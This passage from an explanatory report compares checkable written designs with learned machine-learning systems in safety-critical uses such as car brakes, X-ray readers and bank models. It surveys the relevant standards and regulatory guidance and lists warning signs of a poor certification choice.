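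Rueß and Burton also describe a proposal to judge every system by three properties instead of a fixed procedure. The system must do what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions, its developers must have properly captured what it is supposed to do, and it must cause no unacceptable harm. The first property is close to verification and the second to validation, and all three apply equally to a planner and a network. As of 2022, they had not seen certifiers adopt these properties on a large scale.

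Their doubts about the future are not a reason to reject the simpler options for the cases above, because an emergency brake, an X-ray reader and a benefits calculator each do one limited job, and none has to learn while it operates.

### The case for the better performer

All this assumes that being able to check a system is worth some loss of performance. There is a good argument that it often isn't, because a system that is easy to verify but prevents fewer accidents may lead to more harm overall than one that nobody can fully check.

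Suppose the manufacturer's 500,000 cars would have 1,000 crashes a year of the kind an emergency brake is meant to prevent. A fully written brake prevents 300 of them and causes none. A learned brake prevents 700 but causes some crashes by stopping for no reason. If it causes fewer than 400, it does less harm than the written brake. Insisting on the written brake because it comes with a proof could then mean hundreds of extra crashes a year.

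This also shortens the test. A limit of 400 crashes in 150 million hours is one in 375,000 hours, which the hundred test cars could demonstrate in about 15 months instead of the 34 years needed for the original target. Testing learned systems seems impossible in large part because people compare them with perfection.

Some tasks have no model-driven alternative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that aviation is turning to machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. If the only alternative to a learned system is leaving pilots without help in fog, the comparison should include the harm from having no system.

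The argument is right in principle, but the figure of 700 also needs evidence. One such crash happens every 150,000 hours, so in 15 months the test cars would meet only seven or eight of these situations, far too few to measure how many crashes the brake prevents. The manufacturer could stage more of them on a test track, but it would have to assume that dummies and foam cars are a fair substitute for real people and cars. Developers' own figures can also be too optimistic, as the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis predictor suggested.

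The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Most people in the crashes that the learned brake causes would have been unhurt without it, and many regulators and juries would not simply subtract them from the number of people it saved. Testing can't settle how much weight this deserves, because that is an ethical question.

The performance gap may also be smaller than people expect. When Song and colleagues compared traditional and learned controllers on the same tasks, which kind performed better depended on the task. A combined design may capture most of the benefit, as the restricted camera network does. The case for an unchecked learned system is strongest when someone has measured a large advantage in actual use and no combined design comes close to matching it. Few teams can show this before release, which is a reason to release such systems gradually and count the crashes they cause as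 well as the ones they prevent.

### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

As of early October 2026, the main standards and guidance don't specify which architecture developers should use. They mostly call for evidence, but the amount and kind can depend on the architecture. Several are drafts or under revision.

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers any AI method used in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, although ISO says it focuses mainly on machine learning. ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed product or process requirements, so developers have to build a safety argument for their own project. One clause covers selecting AI technologies and architectures, and another covers validating and approving a system again after retraining.

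Developers use it together with two older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned battery-charge estimator, explains that ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some AI technologies. These probably include a simple written braking rule, so the model-driven design would need less new evidence, even without any formal preference for it.

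ISO has listed the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026. On 7 October it registered projects for a full international standard in several parts, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and Part 2 on general requirements. Neither part is finished, so a team starting now has to work with the 2024 edition.

Outside the car industry, the general reference is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, so it allows for the monitor designs described earlier.

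The report sorts AI systems by usage level and technology class. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarizes the scheme. The usage level runs from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that can't affect the safety function. The technology class depends on whether existing methods are enough to develop and review the system. They are for class I, only partly for class II, and not for class III.

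The hydrogen project itself shows how the scheme can influence a design. Its developers use AI to predict where leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators understand the situation better. The emergency shutdown runs independently of the AI on a conventional logic controller, which puts the AI at level D. A wrong prediction could still mislead an operator, but it couldn't stop the shutdown from working.

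ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional functions that protect AI systems, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

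In aviation, Europe's EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are jointly writing a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It covers only equipment that uses machine learning, so conventional avionics software stays under existing standards such as DO-178C. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The joint committee's slides from August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while an undated EUROCAE page gives 31 December 2026. Anyone planning a certification around the standard should allow for delay.

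For medical devices in the United States, the guidance most relevant to a learned X-ray reader is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Retraining for a new X-ray machine could be one of them, with the six-week test as a condition. This makes learned devices more practical, but the manufacturer has to decide on the test before it sees the retrained network.

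American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, supersedes guidance from 2011. It describes three parts of validation:

- Reviewers examine the design, including its assumptions and choice of data.
- They compare the outputs with what actually happened.
- They keep monitoring performance as products, customers and markets change.

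All three apply to a bank's explicit economic models and to its learned predictors. When it isn't practical to examine the theory behind a predictor, the agencies accept alternatives such as measuring interpretability or comparing the predictor with other models. They also say that risk increases with a model's complexity and number of assumptions, which could count against either kind of system. None of this is enforceable in itself, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with assets above $30 billion.

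The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Banks are still supposed to control excluded systems through their general risk management. Simple rules are easy to check, but somebody still has to be responsible for checking them. The rule at the centre of Robodebt divided a yearly income by 26, which is simple arithmetic, so a definition like this one could easily have missed it.

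### Signs of a bad choice

A specification written or revised after the test results is a warning sign. Suppose a hospital finds that its X-ray program misses 14% of cases and then writes a requirement that it should miss no more than 15%. The program passes, but it was almost certain to. Changing a requirement after a test is sometimes right. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks decided that a behaviour which had failed a check was acceptable, for a reason based on how the system was meant to work. A revised requirement needs both a reason like that and new test data; otherwise it only describes what the system already does.

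Another warning sign is an assumption that nobody is responsible for. The brake's proof relies on the 4 m/s² figure, which depends on the tyres, and the purchasing department chooses those. If it switches to a cheaper supplier, someone has to tell the engineers to measure the figure again. Such gaps are common between teams. The team that trains the camera network may not know that the braking rule relies on it to be accurate to within 2 metres, and may retrain it without telling the people who wrote the rule. A simple check is to pick any assumption in the safety case and ask who would notice if it stopped being true.

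The easiest sign to spot is a test budget too small for the claim. Suppose a team wants to claim a failure rate of one in a million but plans only 10,000 trials. Even if it sees no failures, it can claim only a rate below about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is 300 times worse. This quick calculation is best done before choosing the architecture, because a team that does it afterwards may find that it needs a proof about a system that wasn't designed to be provable.
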